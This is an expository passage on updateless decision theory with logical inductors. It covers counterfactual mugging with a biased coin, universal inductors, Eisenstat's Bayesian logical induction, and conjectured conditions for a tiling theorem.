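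Judging policies from a later day gives the agent better beliefs but loses some of the benefit of choosing early. If the inductor works out the digit on day 500, an agent that judges policies by its beliefs on day 1,000 will refuse to pay. An agent that uses its beliefs on day 10 may pay, but it must also rely on those worse beliefs for everything else.

Garrabrant hoped to solve this with *universal inductors*, a way of presenting logical induction that looks more like a Bayesian prior. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that this didn't work because the method made the agent updateless about which logical theory it was in, but not about the results of computations.

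Demski and colleagues suggest that the agent should use what it has calculated unless it has a particular reason not to. They illustrate this with a mugging in which the coin is biased, every bias is equally likely at first, and the agent sees some practice tosses. Paying is worthwhile if the chance of heads is below 10/11. After eight heads in a row, the agent puts this chance at 9/10 and should pay. After ten, it puts the chance at 11/12 and should refuse. This assumes that Omega, when the coin lands tails, considers what the agent would have done after the same practice tosses. If Omega instead considers what the agent would have done after every possible series of tosses, the agent should ignore the practice tosses and pay.

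An agent can divide its expected value into branches, one for each thing it might observe. If its choice in one branch has almost no effect on the other branches or their probabilities, it can choose as if only that branch existed. A bad early estimate of that branch's probability then does no harm. In ordinary decisions, the agent would therefore act on its latest calculations. In a mugging, its choice affects another branch, so the earlier probabilities matter.

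### Bayesian logical induction

This proposal needs a definition of what an agent observes when it thinks. A logical inductor's prices reflect patterns it has found as well as theorems it has learned, so Demski and colleagues treat the whole list of prices as the observation. A policy is then a rule that assigns an act to every possible list. However, the inductor prices only finitely many sentences each day, and a sentence that states all of those prices is far longer than any sentence it prices. The inductor therefore has no credences about which list it will have later.

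Sam Eisenstat proposed a way to add them, called Bayesian logical induction, which Demski and colleagues describe. It keeps the inductor's ordinary prices, rounded so that each day has only finitely many possible lists. It then assigns credences to the long sentences so that they meet two main conditions:

- Given that a later list will be Q, today's credence in a sentence is the price that Q assigns to it. If several later lists are given, the latest one counts.
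- Today's credence in a sentence is the average of the prices it might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely each list is.

For example, suppose a sentence costs 60 cents today, and tomorrow's list is equally likely to price it at 90 or 30 cents. The average is 60, as required. If the price rises to 90 cents, the change is now an ordinary Bayesian update on which list came up. The result is still a logical inductor, and an updateless agent can ask today which policy would be best across all of tomorrow's possible lists.

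The conditions don't guarantee sensible credences about those lists, because an inductor that is certain tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's also meets the conditions. If the prices then changed, it would have to update on an event to which it had given probability 0, and Bayes' rule doesn't define such an update. Its ordinary prices might also show that it expects changes, which contradicts its certainty about the lists. Demski and colleagues regard Eisenstat's proposal as incomplete for this reason.

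The agent must also estimate what would happen if it took a certain act after seeing a certain list. The sentences describing these outcomes are also too long for the inductor to evaluate, so it has to extrapolate from shorter ones. Demski and colleagues suggest two further requirements. The expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values, and an agent that believes a general claim should believe its instances at least as strongly, even when they are very long. Martín Soto proposed the requirement about instances. He and Demski had worked in 2023 on an earlier updateless agent based on logical induction, which Demski and colleagues say was not very good and led to no tiling theorem. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that some form of the new requirements would be enough for such a theorem. The requirements also don't explain what would happen if an agent took an act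 that it can already prove it won't take.
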